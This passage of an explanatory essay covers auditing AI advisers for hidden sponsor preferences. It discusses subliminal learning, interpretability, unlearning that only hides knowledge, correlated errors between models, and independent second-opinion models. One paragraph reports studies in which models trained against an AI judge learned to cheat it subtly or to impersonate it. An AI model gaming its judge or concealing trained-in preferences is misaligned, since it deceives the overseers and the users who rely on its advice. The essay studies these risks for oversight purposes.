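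*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and a different group of co-authors ran in 2025. They instructed one model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers. Although the lists never mentioned cats, the second model sometimes took on the obsession, with replies such as "Purrfect!" The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also found it in smaller models with downloadable weights.

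The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute way of training a model by adding a small set of adjustable weights. If that is right, the danger depends on the training method, and developers may be able to avoid it. The danger would still matter in practice because many companies adapt models this way.

A preliminary experiment by Long and Paulo, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), did without the first model. They trained models on lists of random numbers and calculated which numbers pushed a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. They could change the answer by leaving selected numbers out of training. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between repeated runs of the same training, so a reviewer could not draw up a list of suspicious numbers to remove.

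Neither experiment tested commercial advice, and a favourite animal is very different from a preference for one airline. But companies often train models on text written by other models. If an owner used a sales assistant to write practice conversations for its adviser, the adviser might pick up the sales assistant's preferences even if every product name were removed. The safest precaution is to keep all of the sales assistant's output out of the adviser's training, including text unrelated to sales.

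### Whether anyone could inspect the barrier

The settlement's monitors could visit the banks' offices and read their policies. An inspector of an AI adviser would need to find out whether commercial preferences in one part of the network affect the recommendations. Recent research has made networks easier to interpret, but that may not answer this question.

A network contains many small units called neurons, whose activity varies with the text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were largely mistaken in their long-held view that most neurons in language models mix unrelated ideas. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that in one model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these cases have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.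 He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that neurons are predictable and that people can describe them concisely.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that neurons isolate subjects from each other, because a neuron with an easily described job can still be used for unrelated subjects. In a Llama model, for example, a single neuron helps produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

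An adviser could similarly have a neuron that makes a certain airline's name more likely, and use it both to answer factual questions and to favour a sponsor. An inspector could understand that neuron perfectly and still not know whether sponsorship affects the advice. The preference might also come from small effects of several hundred neurons, each with a legitimate main function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even simple knowledge is spread out.

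Larger models can also take more work to inspect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An inspector may therefore have much more to check in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear on its own.

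Inspectors have had more success when they look for a particular problem. Researchers test auditing tools by training a model to misbehave and asking an investigator to work out what is wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In one such test, AI agents with the tool did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the models they studied had traits from subliminal learning.

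An owner could help an auditor in the same way by keeping a copy of its adviser from before commercial training. But a real audit is harder than these tests, because nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find. A preference for sponsors would be good evidence that the barrier failed, but an auditor who doesn't find one may have missed it.

Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. An inspector should therefore not accept good behaviour as proof of separation. It is better to interfere with the model, either by deleting the commercial part and seeing whether recommendations change, or by training the remaining model on a few sponsored examples and measuring how quickly the commercial preference returns. If it returns much faster than in a model that never had commercial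 training, the deletion was probably incomplete.

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of fully breaking models down into understandable components, and towards more immediate safety work such as investigating particular cases of bad behaviour. Full explanations of large models may not arrive soon, so for an AI adviser it is more realistic to investigate whether sponsorship changes the advice than to explain fully how the model reaches its recommendations.

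### A second opinion from another model

A user can check an AI adviser's answer by asking another model, just as bank customers could consult independent research. The second answer is less useful if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two advisers each give a wrong yes-or-no recommendation in 10% of cases. The table shows how often they are wrong when they agree.

| When the first adviser is wrong, the second is also wrong | Both are wrong | Share of agreed recommendations that are wrong |
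|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time, so the errors are unrelated | 1% of all cases | 1.2% |
| 50% of the time | 5% of all cases | 5.6% |
| Always | 10% of all cases | 10% |

Agreement between two AI advisers is very reassuring if their errors are unrelated, but the user learns nothing from asking the second if it always repeats the first one's mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share mistakes. The study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models could agree more often than that because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But tempting answers alone would not explain why agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the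 same underlying design.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the best available model may repeat the first adviser's mistakes. A weak model, however, will raise many false alarms. The most useful second adviser may be a slightly less accurate model that makes mistakes on different questions.

Shared errors and shared interests are separate problems, and an auditor would have to test for each. Two models from unrelated developers may have learned the same exaggerated claims from the same websites, even if nobody paid for them. Models may also make quite different factual mistakes but still recommend the same hotel chain because it pays both owners. To find shared errors, the auditor would ask both models questions with known answers. To find shared interests, the auditor would change the sponsor and check whether the recommendations change.

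A second model that reads the first adviser's answer before judging it may accept an argument because it is persuasive, or may favour an answer that resembles what it would have written. The owner can avoid both problems by asking it the original question separately. If the second model has to judge answers, the owner can measure any favouritism by giving it pairs that people rated equally good, without saying which model wrote them, and counting how often it prefers its own.

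The owner should also keep the second model's verdicts out of the adviser's training score. Ward and colleagues cite studies in which models trained against an AI judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to trick the judge by impersonating it. Once the verdicts count toward the score, the second model's agreement is no longer independent evidence that the advice is good.

### Who should choose and pay the second adviser

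An owner that chooses its own second adviser has the same conflict of interest as a bank that picks its own outside analysts. Under the settlement, the bank paid for the outside analysts but an independent consultant chose them. The same arrangement would suit AI advisers reasonably well, as long as the owner commits the money in advance and cannot end the contract because it dislikes an answer.

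The consultant would still need to consider accuracy and conflicts of interest, but would also need to test how often each candidate model makes the same mistakes as the main adviser. The consultant would have to repeat this test after major updates to either model.

Users could pay for the second adviser instead, which would give its provider a clearer reason to serve them. But few people were willing to pay for independent stock research, and those who most need a second opinion on a loan may be least able to afford one. A free second adviser may also carry advertising, possibly from the same companies.

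Bank customers made little use of the research even when it was free, but an AI service can make a second opinion much easier to use. It can put the same question to another model in seconds and show any disagreement before the user buys. This would cost far less than employing analysts, though someone would still have to pay the consultant. A second opinion would be most worthwhile for loans, insurance and investments, where one bad recommendation can cost a user thousands of dollars.
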